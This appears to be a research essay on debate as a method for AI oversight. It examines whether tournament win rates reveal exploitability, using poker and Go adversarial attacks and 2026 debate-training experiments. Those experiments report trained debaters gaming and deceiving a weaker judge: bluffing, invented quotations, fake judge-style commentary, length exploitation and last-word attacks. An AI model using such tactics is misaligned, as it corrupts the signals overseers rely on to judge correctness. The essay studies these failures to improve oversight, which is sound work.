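Ordinary chatbots can mostly be ranked in a consistent order by their debate results, so if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) had eleven models debate 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer, and the other proposed and defended an alternative. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping roles, and GPT-4o judged the 5,500 debates. They found only one marginal violation of transitivity among the 55 pairings, and none in the rankings on a second set of questions.

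Cao and Zhao conclude that binary search can place a new model in a ranking. If the model beats one reference model and loses to another, it probably belongs between them, so about four matches would replace eleven. But the new model would then skip most of the opponents, possibly including the only one that beats it.

Cao and Zhao's debaters ranged from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek V3, and such large differences in general ability would tend to mask any cycles. None of the models had been trained to debate, let alone to beat a particular opponent. A few small cycles appeared when Cao and Zhao counted only debates in which a model defended the official answer, or only those in which it challenged that answer. Combining the two roles removed almost all of them. This makes the ranking more consistent, but it could also hide a debater that defends the truth badly against one rival and makes up for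 it when the roles are reversed.

Strategies may behave differently from models. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) compared three fixed rhetorical strategies over 450 debates and found that the cyclic part accounted for 87% of the variation in results. With only three strategies, though, random noise alone would produce a cyclic share of one third on average. Debaters with similar ability but different styles are closer to this case than to Cao and Zhao's, and two checkpoints from separate training runs could easily be such debaters.

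Some cycles may come from the judge. A model judge can prefer A's text to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such preferences are strongly associated with sensitivity to the order of the texts. It also found that ratings of 20 models from a round robin agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, than comparisons with one fixed baseline did. Ratings are useful for a general ranking because averaging over many opponents smooths out the judge's inconsistencies. But those inconsistencies matter when measuring exploitability, because an opponent can use them to win.

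So we can reasonably expect ratings to rank debaters of very different ability correctly. There is much less reason to think that AI debaters have reached the narrow top of the spinning top. In most of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had chosen its evidence poorly. Uneven skill of this kind produces cycles among middling players.

### Extending ratings to stronger debaters

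*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses Elo to predict how well weaker AI systems could supervise much stronger ones. Debate is one of its four test games. The judge plays against the debaters and wins by picking the correct answer, so each model gets one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The paper plots both ratings against the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a proxy for general ability, and fits lines through the points.

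On questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and a fourth showed little trend for either role. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

The flat line has a simpler explanation. Each result pairs one judge model with one debater model, which argues both sides. If the debater becomes more persuasive, both sides improve and much of the effect cancels out. They partly acknowledge this when they call the flat line an expected result of the adversarial format. The debater rating is therefore another form of accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, and it doesn't show what happens when a strong dishonest debater faces a weaker honest one.

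Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to estimate a 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate when the strongest system is 400 Arena points above the first overseer. A judge who guessed would succeed half the time. The estimates for the other three games, where guessing rarely works, range from 9.4% to 13.5%. Engels and colleagues allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. They multiply the chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

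The debate models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the 400-point gap is larger than any gap in the data. To reach it, the estimate relies on several assumptions:

- The lines stay straight. The general theory in the paper expects skill to level off once a model has mastered a game, and this did happen in a simple counting game, but the oversight estimates assume that it doesn't happen.
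- One rating per role is enough to predict every pairing, so no debater has a special advantage over a particular judge.
- Stronger debaters will behave like the ones in the experiment, which followed prompts and had no training to mislead a judge. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuned adversaries would be more realistic, but many of their models were proprietary and couldn't be fine-tuned. They also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.
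- Success at one step of the chain doesn't depend on what happened at earlier steps.

Researchers could check the first two assumptions by refitting the lines without the strongest models and seeing how well they predict those models' performance. To check the third, they would need to train a debater to win against a specific judge and opponent, because a line fitted to models without such training can't predict how much a debater would gain from it.

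## Have top-ranked players in other games turned out to be exploitable?

Top-ranked programs in poker and Go have often turned out to be exploitable by wide margins. Researchers have measured both how well programs for these games do in tournaments and how much they lose to an opponent built to beat them. The games differ from debate in important ways, but they are the best evidence on how far apart the two measures can be.

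### Limit poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 game states. A computer that examined three billion of them a second would need ten years to find an exact best response. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. Much of the saving comes from reusing calculations. The program under test can't see its opponent's cards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and one lookup covers all the hands (up to 1,326) that the opponent could hold.

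They applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A player that always folds loses 750, because it gives up a full big blind in half its games and half a big blind in the rest. Strong professionals aim to win at least 50.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Loss to a best response |
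| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO by only 3 in direct play, but it would lose more than twice as much as Hyperborean.IRO against a best response. PULPO was even more exploitable, and it won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against all entrants. Its developers had accepted greater exploitability to get better results against weak opponents.

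The tournament results did give some indication of exploitability. Littlerock did worst on both measures, and all seven programs were much less exploitable than a player that always calls (1,163) or always raises (3,698). The University of Alberta's entries also became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the field was making progress, but that low exploitability doesn't guarantee winning a competition.

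Exploitability was also hard to guess. For a 2008 match against people, the Alberta team built some aggressive strategies by solving a version of poker that paid winners more than they would really receive. The strategy built with a 7% bonus lost 227 to a best response, slightly less than the 235 that the ordinary strategy lost, even though experienced players would expect such aggressive strategies to beat weak opponents but be more exploitable.

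More training sometimes made programs more exploitable. Developers couldn't solve the full game, so they grouped similar hands together and solved the resulting smaller game. As training continued, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A debate developer who tests only against a restricted set of attackers could see the same misleading improvement.

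These weaknesses were fixable. By 2015, a program called Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. Researchers who later studied the no-limit game credit much of that progress to being able to measure exploitability.

### No-limit poker

When players can choose their own bet sizes, the number of decision points rises above 10^160 and nobody can compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built a simple attacker that has access to its opponent's strategy and looks only one action ahead:

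1. It begins by treating all the hands its opponent could hold as equally likely. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the hands with which the opponent would often act that way.
2. For each possible bet, it calculates how often the opponent would fold, and how often its own hand would win if both players then bet nothing more.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if no action has a positive value.

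The attacker plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on its opponent's exploitability.

The top three programs at the 2016 competition differed by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their matches. The attacker showed that Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third, could each be made to lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. That is more than 130 times the largest gap among the top three, and more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling couldn't test the winner in time, but expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit on the competition's disk.

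Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the tournament, but the attacker won about 4,020 per hand from Slumbot and 3,300 from Act1. The tournament order therefore didn't predict which of the two would lose less to this attacker. These figures are lower bounds on how much each program could lose, so they don't prove that Act1 was harder to exploit.

Most of the programs' losses came from grouping similar hands together. The attacker could get most of its winnings with just a few ordinary bet sizes that the programs had prepared for. All the leading programs used some form of this grouping, so it is unsurprising that their matches against one another didn't reveal how much it could lose them.

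Another program in the study distinguished every hand but was prepared for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. An attacker limited to the same sizes lost 536 per hand, and even an exact best response under that limit would have won only 90. When Lisý and Bowling gave their attacker 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The program had looked safe because the test used only the bet sizes it was prepared for. The equivalent mistake in debate would be to test a debater only against the kinds of argument used in its training.

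### Why near-perfect play doesn't punish weak opponents

Timbers and colleagues tested a Leduc poker program that was slightly more exploitable than a player that acts at random. A near-perfect player won far less against it than a best response would have.

A small bluffing game shows how this can happen. There is one chip in the pot. Ann is equally likely to receive a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only she knows which she has. She can bet one chip or check, and if she bets, Ben must call or fold. Ann's safest strategy is to bet all her winning hands and half her losing ones, so a third of her bets are bluffs. If Ben calls, he gains two chips a third of the time and loses one chip two thirds of the time, so on average he gains nothing, the same as if he folds.

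| Ben's response to a bet | Ann's average winnings with her safest strategy | Ann's average winnings with a best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always folds | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Always calls | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If Ann plays the safest strategy, she wins the same amount from all three versions of Ben, although two of them are exploitable. To win more from a Ben who always folds, she would have to bluff with every losing hand, which a Ben who called more often could exploit.

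Near-perfect play does profit from outright blunders, such as folding a hand that can't lose, so how much of an opponent's weakness it reveals depends on which mistakes the opponent makes. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the near-perfect player won more than 80% of what a best response would have won, compared with 30% in Leduc.

### When the two measures agree

The strongest recent evidence in favour of win rates comes from Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with hidden information, including versions of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinct situations. Across more than 7,000 training runs, exploitability and head-to-head results showed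 similar patterns.

This supports using tournaments to compare training methods. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular player is safe, because a pattern across many runs can hold even when individual players depart from it. Rudolph and colleagues call head-to-head results unsatisfactory, because player A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, and because different papers use different opponents. They also observe that players with low exploitability tend to win reliably in complex games. Debate experiments depend on the converse, that players who win reliably have low exploitability, and the poker results contradict that.

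In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured the exploitability of programs that their system had evolved to win matches. Several evolved components made the programs less exploitable, although they had not been selected for that. But another component, which guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its actions, raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Such guesses help against a predictable opponent, but a deceptive one can use them to mislead the program.

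In games where researchers can't compute a best response, they still rely on head-to-head matches. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for mid-sized games but describes head-to-head performance as the standard measure for large ones. In *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), matches in a large version of Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids, didn't distinguish between the methods compared. The paper cautions that such matches measure performance against a particular pool of opponents, not how hard a player is to exploit.

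### Attacks on Go programs

A top player can be exploitable even in a game with no hidden information. In Go, both players see the whole board, and programs have been far stronger than people for years.

Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. Even without searching ahead, this version won every game against two older Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that with 800 steps of search per move it played somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best. After a day of training on 68 of Google's specialised chips, the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 steps of search.

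The attacker won by exploiting how computers score the final board. When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before counting. Most Go software counts the board as it stands. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and AlphaZero then passed, ending the game, while dead stones were still in its territory. AlphaZero's estimated chance of winning was high, and it would have won under human scoring, but the software awarded the game to the attacker.

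Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against this patched version, found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. Searching that many steps takes over an hour per move on a good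 home computer.

Elo ratings are a very poor measure of this attacker's strength. Its 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is over 600 points above the best human even when it searches only 512 steps. Adding these leads would put the attacker at least 1,200 points above the best human, but amateurs beat it. The result is also evidence against the hope that cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, are rare among strong players of real games.

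KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Once the attacker had found the ring trick, people could copy it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

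### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table compares the results of their attacks with those of the original attack.

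| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo after a year of defensive training | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo after 17 months of defensive training | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
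| The same program, different attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's compute, using a lower estimate of what KataGo's training took. The 467% is so high because the new program had little training and the figure includes the cost of the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took less compute than training the new program.)

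The defences did work against the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, with losses in the low single digits. New attackers still beat it, mostly with variations on the same ring. A tournament against every attacker known at the time would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Defensive training made some attacks much harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But the training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the retrained version lost 66% of its games to the original program. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences.

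Tseng and colleagues doubt that the type of neural network causes the weakness, because the program with the vision transformer had it too. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays against a copy of itself has little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. If they are right, AI debaters may have a similar weakness, since debate also relies on self-play.

### How far does the analogy with debate go?

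The rules decide who wins in poker and Go, but a fallible judge decides who wins a debate. An attacker in debate can therefore also win through judge hacking, which makes a high exploitability figure harder to interpret.

The early-pass exploit against KataGo is the closest parallel to a flawed judge. The attacker's wins would have been losses under human scoring, while the stones KataGo lost in the ring attack would still have been captured. Debate researchers could make the same distinction by using careful people or an answer key to check which of an attacker's wins hold up. Wins that depend on a scoring flaw still count as exploits, though. Wang and colleagues stress that KataGo had trained under the computer rules it lost by, so it could have learned to avoid the early pass.

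Unlike a Go referee, a debate judge can also protect a debater who overlooks an obviously false claim, because the judge may notice it. This helps only if the judge can check the claim, and in many debate experiments the judge can't read the text under discussion.

Debate also differs from poker and Go in that one side defends the correct answer, and a debater's losses matter most when it is on that side. An attacker that wins 97% of its debates must win nearly all of them on both sides, but one that wins 65% might make most of its gains when its opponent is defending a false answer.

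The compute figures for Go don't apply to debate either. Wang and colleagues' attacker started from a random network and had to practise against weak versions of KataGo before it could win. A debate attacker could start as a copy of the debater, which already wins half its debates and writes fluent arguments. Training would then take much less compute, but the copy may also miss weaknesses that an attacker trained from scratch would find.

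The attackers in these experiments also had unusual access to their opponents. The poker methods use the opponent's full strategy, and the Go attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked. Johanson and colleagues doubt that a player without knowledge of the full strategy could have won as much as their best responses did. But developers testing their own debater would have this kind of access, and the person who copied the ring attack needed only game records.

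Published attacks are a biased sample, since failed ones attract less attention. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker for chess, but it failed against later versions of its target. The 2010 poker results are less open to this objection, because an exact calculation shows how exploitable a program is, whether or not it is weak. All seven programs lost far more to a best response than to the top-ranked program.

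Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed well suited to building a robust player. Programs play it far better than people do, and each turn offers only a few hundred legal moves. A debater's opponent can write almost anything, so the debater has many more lines of attack to defend against.

Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Each of the Go attacks had a refutation simple enough for an amateur to find, but programs that could beat the best human players missed it.

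## What exploits have appeared when debaters were trained, and which measures showed them?

In 2026, two groups of researchers trained critics by reinforcement learning, and both critics learned to win some debates by misleading the judge. A third group instead selected the most damaging critiques from large samples, and found that stronger critics did not measurably change the quality of the proposer's answers. None of the three trained an attacker purely to beat one frozen debater, as researchers did in Go. But a critic in training is rewarded for beating the current proposer, which creates similar pressure, so these experiments give some idea of what exploits in debate look like and how to notice them.

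### Why a win rate can hide a failing judge

In all three experiments, the proposer gives its own answer to a question and the critic argues against it. Because researchers don't assign the answers, they can also measure *answer accuracy*, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Judge accuracy is still the share of verdicts that are correct.

Let *a* be answer accuracy, *r* the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects, and *s* the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Then

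**proposer's win rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s**

**judge accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − s)**

Two imaginary training runs show how little the win rate reveals by itself:

| | Answer accuracy | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run X | 50% | 10% | 14% | 52% | 88% |
| Run Y | 80% | 40% | 20% | 52% | 64% |

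The proposer wins equally often in both runs, but in run Y it solves far more problems and the judge makes three times as many mistakes.

The win rate is more useful alongside a rough estimate of the proposer's answer accuracy, *a*, because the judge must be wrong in at least |proposer's win rate − *a*| of the debates. If a proposer is right 65% of the time, its critic should win 35% of their debates, so if the critic wins 95%, the judge is wrong at least 60% of the time. A small gap doesn't show that the judge is accurate, however. In run X the win rate and accuracy differ by only 2 points, but the judge still gets 12% of verdicts wrong.

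### A critic that condemns every solution

One of the two training experiments used open models and competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent with their own. Qwen3-30B learned to be both proposer and critic, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. In the short version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer version, the proposer could answer the critique, and the critic then replied again. For comparison, the researchers also trained one proposer with no critic and another on the correct answers.

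Answer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended up between the proposer with no critic and the one trained on correct answers, as supporters of debate would hope. But in the longer version, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The researchers found the cause by reading debates. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Judge accuracy also declined, though more slowly, when the judge was Qwen3-30B, which had been almost perfect at the start.

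The win rate showed that the critic was winning more, but not whether it was finding more mistakes or bluffing more. A cross-play table has the same limitation, because later critics would beat early proposers more often than early critics did, which looks like healthy progress. Answer accuracy was rising, so it gave no warning either. Judge accuracy revealed the problem, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had the correct answers.

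A proposer can keep improving while the judge gets worse, because training compares several attempts at the same question and rewards each one for doing better than their average. A critic that lowers every score by the same amount therefore doesn't change the rewards. Suppose the critic's bluffing cuts the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, judge accuracy drops from 81% to 48%. But a correct solution is still 20 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions, though with a weaker signal. Arcadia Alignment also says that judge accuracy needn't rise for the proposer to improve, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

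This failure also doesn't mean that the proposer is exploitable in the strict sense. If no solution, however well written, could survive the critic's final attack, the proposer had no better play. The weakness is in the judge, who responds to tone, and in the protocol, which gives the critic the last word. Simultaneous final statements might fix the protocol, but the judge would still respond to tone.

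The main results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the experiment artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### What the proposer learned with and without a critic

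Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of the problems alone. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

With no critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answer accuracy peaked and then fell. It took unjustified shortcuts, wrote with unearned authority and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also added commentary to its solutions as though the judge or a critic had written it, about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

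Training with a critic largely prevented this. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but its other tricks didn't appear, and answer accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without debate.

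The two-point difference is small and less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they calculated it as if several attempts at the same question were independent. They rightly consider the stability more important, because a developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop training at the 72.6% peak. Without them, the developer would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model.

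Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance in this experiment with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because a judge who accepts everything is right whenever the proposer is, so its accuracy rises as the proposer improves.

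Testing on new questions wouldn't have exposed the exploits either. A model trained on correct answers does noticeably better on its training questions than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's flaws are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Rerunning a tournament match on fresh questions removes luck from the result, but a trick that works on the judge will still work.

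Prompting a model to deceive also turned out to be a weak substitute for training an attacker. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers convincingly, it did so at first, but it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They think solving them was the easier way to win. This result is encouraging for debate, at least on mathematics with this judge, but a model that has learned to deceive would be a harder test.

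### Critics that win by length and bluff

The critic was harder to control than the proposer. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that answer accuracy then collapsed. They think that with current models a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

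The win rate alone would have shown that something was wrong here, because a proposer that solves around two thirds of the problems should not lose nearly every debate.

Kenton and colleagues responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing them more the further they ran over. Under these limits the critic mostly pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, which rarely won it a majority of the judge's votes. At 150 words it became more aggressive, used emphatic formatting and sometimes dominated, though answer accuracy held up. Instructions made little difference, as a critic told to confirm correct solutions came to behave just like one told to argue against them.

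The same limits worked less well with a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and kept its responses under fifty words, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply brought answer accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, but the proposer's replies became emphatic and accusatory.

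A word limit resembles the restricted bet sizes that made one poker program look safe. However, poker opponents were free to bet other amounts, while the rules of a debate can hold every critic to the limit. This experiment only penalized critics for exceeding it, so a critic could still do so if the extra words won enough votes. The limit also restricts honest critics, because if a subtle error takes 300 words to explain clearly, a critic with 150 words may fail to convince the judge. The proposer can then benefit from errors of that kind.

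### A cross-play table from one training run

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that neither player is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues took checkpoints from a run with a 100-word limit and had each one debate a copy of itself and opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. The invented proposer win rates below show how to read a table of such results.

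| | Proposer at 15% of training | Proposer at 20% | Proposer at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic at 15% | 60% | 64% | not played |
| Critic at 20% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| Critic at 25% | not played | 56% | 60% |

The proposer's win rate rises along each row, where the critic is fixed, so the proposer is improving. It falls from top to bottom of each column, where the proposer is fixed, so the critic is improving too. The self-play win rate, on the diagonal, stays at 60% and doesn't show either improvement.

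In the real table, proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. Answer accuracy levelled off at about the same time as the proposers did. Given this table, the steady win rates late in training probably didn't hide rapid improvement by both players.

Each entry gives a lower bound on what an opponent could gain. In the invented table, a later proposer gains 4 points against the critic at 20%, and a later critic gains 4 points against the proposer at 20%, so the two-role gap for that pair is at least 8 points. When every entry is the same, the lower bound is zero. That doesn't show that the players had reached an equilibrium, because the gap can't be negative for any pair.

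We should also expect flat results when opponents are nearly identical. If a critic changes so little over 5% of training that 97% of its debates would come out word for word the same, its win rate against any proposer can change by at most 3 points, whether that proposer is excellent or has a glaring weakness. A best response to that proposer might argue quite differently from every checkpoint in the run.

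Learning may have stopped while the model still had more to learn. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does. So the critic in the Gemini experiment might not have been using all of the model's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

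Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can also miss slow cycles. If strategies drift gradually round a loop, each checkpoint beats the one just before it, and the table appears to show steady progress. In this run, the early progress was probably real, because answer accuracy also rose, but this check again requires the correct answers. Having distant checkpoints debate each other would test for cycles directly. It would also show whether late critics can still expose the mistakes of early proposers, a skill that Irving and colleagues feared debaters might lose in self-play. With checkpoints at every 5% of training, a full table has 441 pairings instead of 61, so it needs about seven times as many debates but no further training.

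### When a stronger critic changes nothing

Arcadia Alignment searched through sampled arguments on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Each solution's rating was the average score the judge would give if the critic drew ten of 50 critiques at random and used the most damaging one. The proposer then drew several solutions and chose the one with the highest rating.

Without a critic, choosing among more solutions raised the proposer's win rate on the programming problems but lowered its answer accuracy, so anyone watching only the win rate would have thought the proposer was improving. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Letting that critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques brought no measurable further improvement on any of the three kinds of task.

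This result doesn't measure exploitability, even though it comes from optimising a critic, because the experiment measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions rather than how often the critic could beat them. A critic that lowered the scores of all solutions equally would win many more debates without changing which solutions were chosen. So the finding that a stronger critic makes the choices neither better nor worse doesn't establish that the proposer's best solutions are robust.

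There are also reasons to think the critic was weak. Under the best-of-10 rule, it uses the most damaging of its 50 critiques only 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10). Arcadia Alignment also turned off the model's hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious. Stronger selection also left fewer critiques behind each estimate, so small effects couldn't be distinguished from noise. The group says its results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps, harms or makes no difference.

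On five of the ten programming problems, though, a stronger critic did help, usually because it worked out a numerical example on which the program failed. On another problem, even the stronger critic couldn't find such an example, and optimising the critic made the proposer's choices worse.

One published example shows why the judge's score is an uncertain guide to a critique's quality. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique and 0% after a strong one. The strong critique was right that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. It tested a network with two points joined to a centre, where the program's answer is 6, and claimed the correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point,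 one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the second point.

In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the proposer's choices. Finding the most damaging of these critiques added little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. So in most of these tests, extra critiques helped by making the scores less noisy rather than by providing a tougher opponent.

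Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about frozen critics. In their preliminary runs, training a proposer against a frozen critic worked no better than training it with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two results are compatible if the proposers differed in how far they adapted. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form one fixed scoring system. A proposer trained for many steps can find that system's flaws, while one choosing among a few dozen solutions may not. On this reading, Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from a stronger critic partly because its proposer hadn't yet learned to beat the ordinary one.

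### Finding failures without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers confirmed the failures by comparing verdicts or solutions with correct answers, then read debates to find out what had gone wrong. But developers most need debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where they have no answer key to train on directly. Without one, they can easily mistake a judge's approval for quality. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails because those verdicts don't reliably track whether an answer is correct.

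With 200 expert-checked answers, developers can still catch large failures. The standard error of judge accuracy is then at most 3.5 points, so a fall from 81% to 48% would be unmistakable. But a developer would need about 3,800 checked questions per run to detect a two-point difference in answer accuracy, like the one between debate and no critic in the Gemini experiment.

Where experts are too expensive, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This should catch exploits that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss any that fool both, and models from the same developer may well share such weaknesses.

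Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing the correct answers. Anyone who reads a sample of debates from different stages of training can see the proposer's fake commentary, the judge's shrinking assessments and a critic that never concedes. Reading the debates also helps guard against measurement errors. When Guan and Hou tested prover–estimator debate with a small Llama model before any training, some rounds appeared to show perfectly accurate probabilities because the model had failed to give a valid probability, which left no error to count.

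Reading what debaters write works best for catching crude exploits. A reader can spot capital letters and invented quotations without knowing any mathematics, but a false step in a long proof may look just like a true one. Measuring accuracy against an answer key can also miss the false step, because a solution with bad reasoning still counts as correct if its final answer is right.

### Does it matter how the critic wins?

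Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's behaviour mostly doesn't matter, because after training they would keep only the proposer's first answer from each debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer's first answers become more accurate and better aligned.

A dishonest critique is not always a failure of debate. In the Qwen experiment, answer accuracy improved even though the critic was attacking correct solutions, and users of the trained proposer would never see those attacks. A drop in judge accuracy is a warning about the training signal, but it doesn't prove that the final model is worse.

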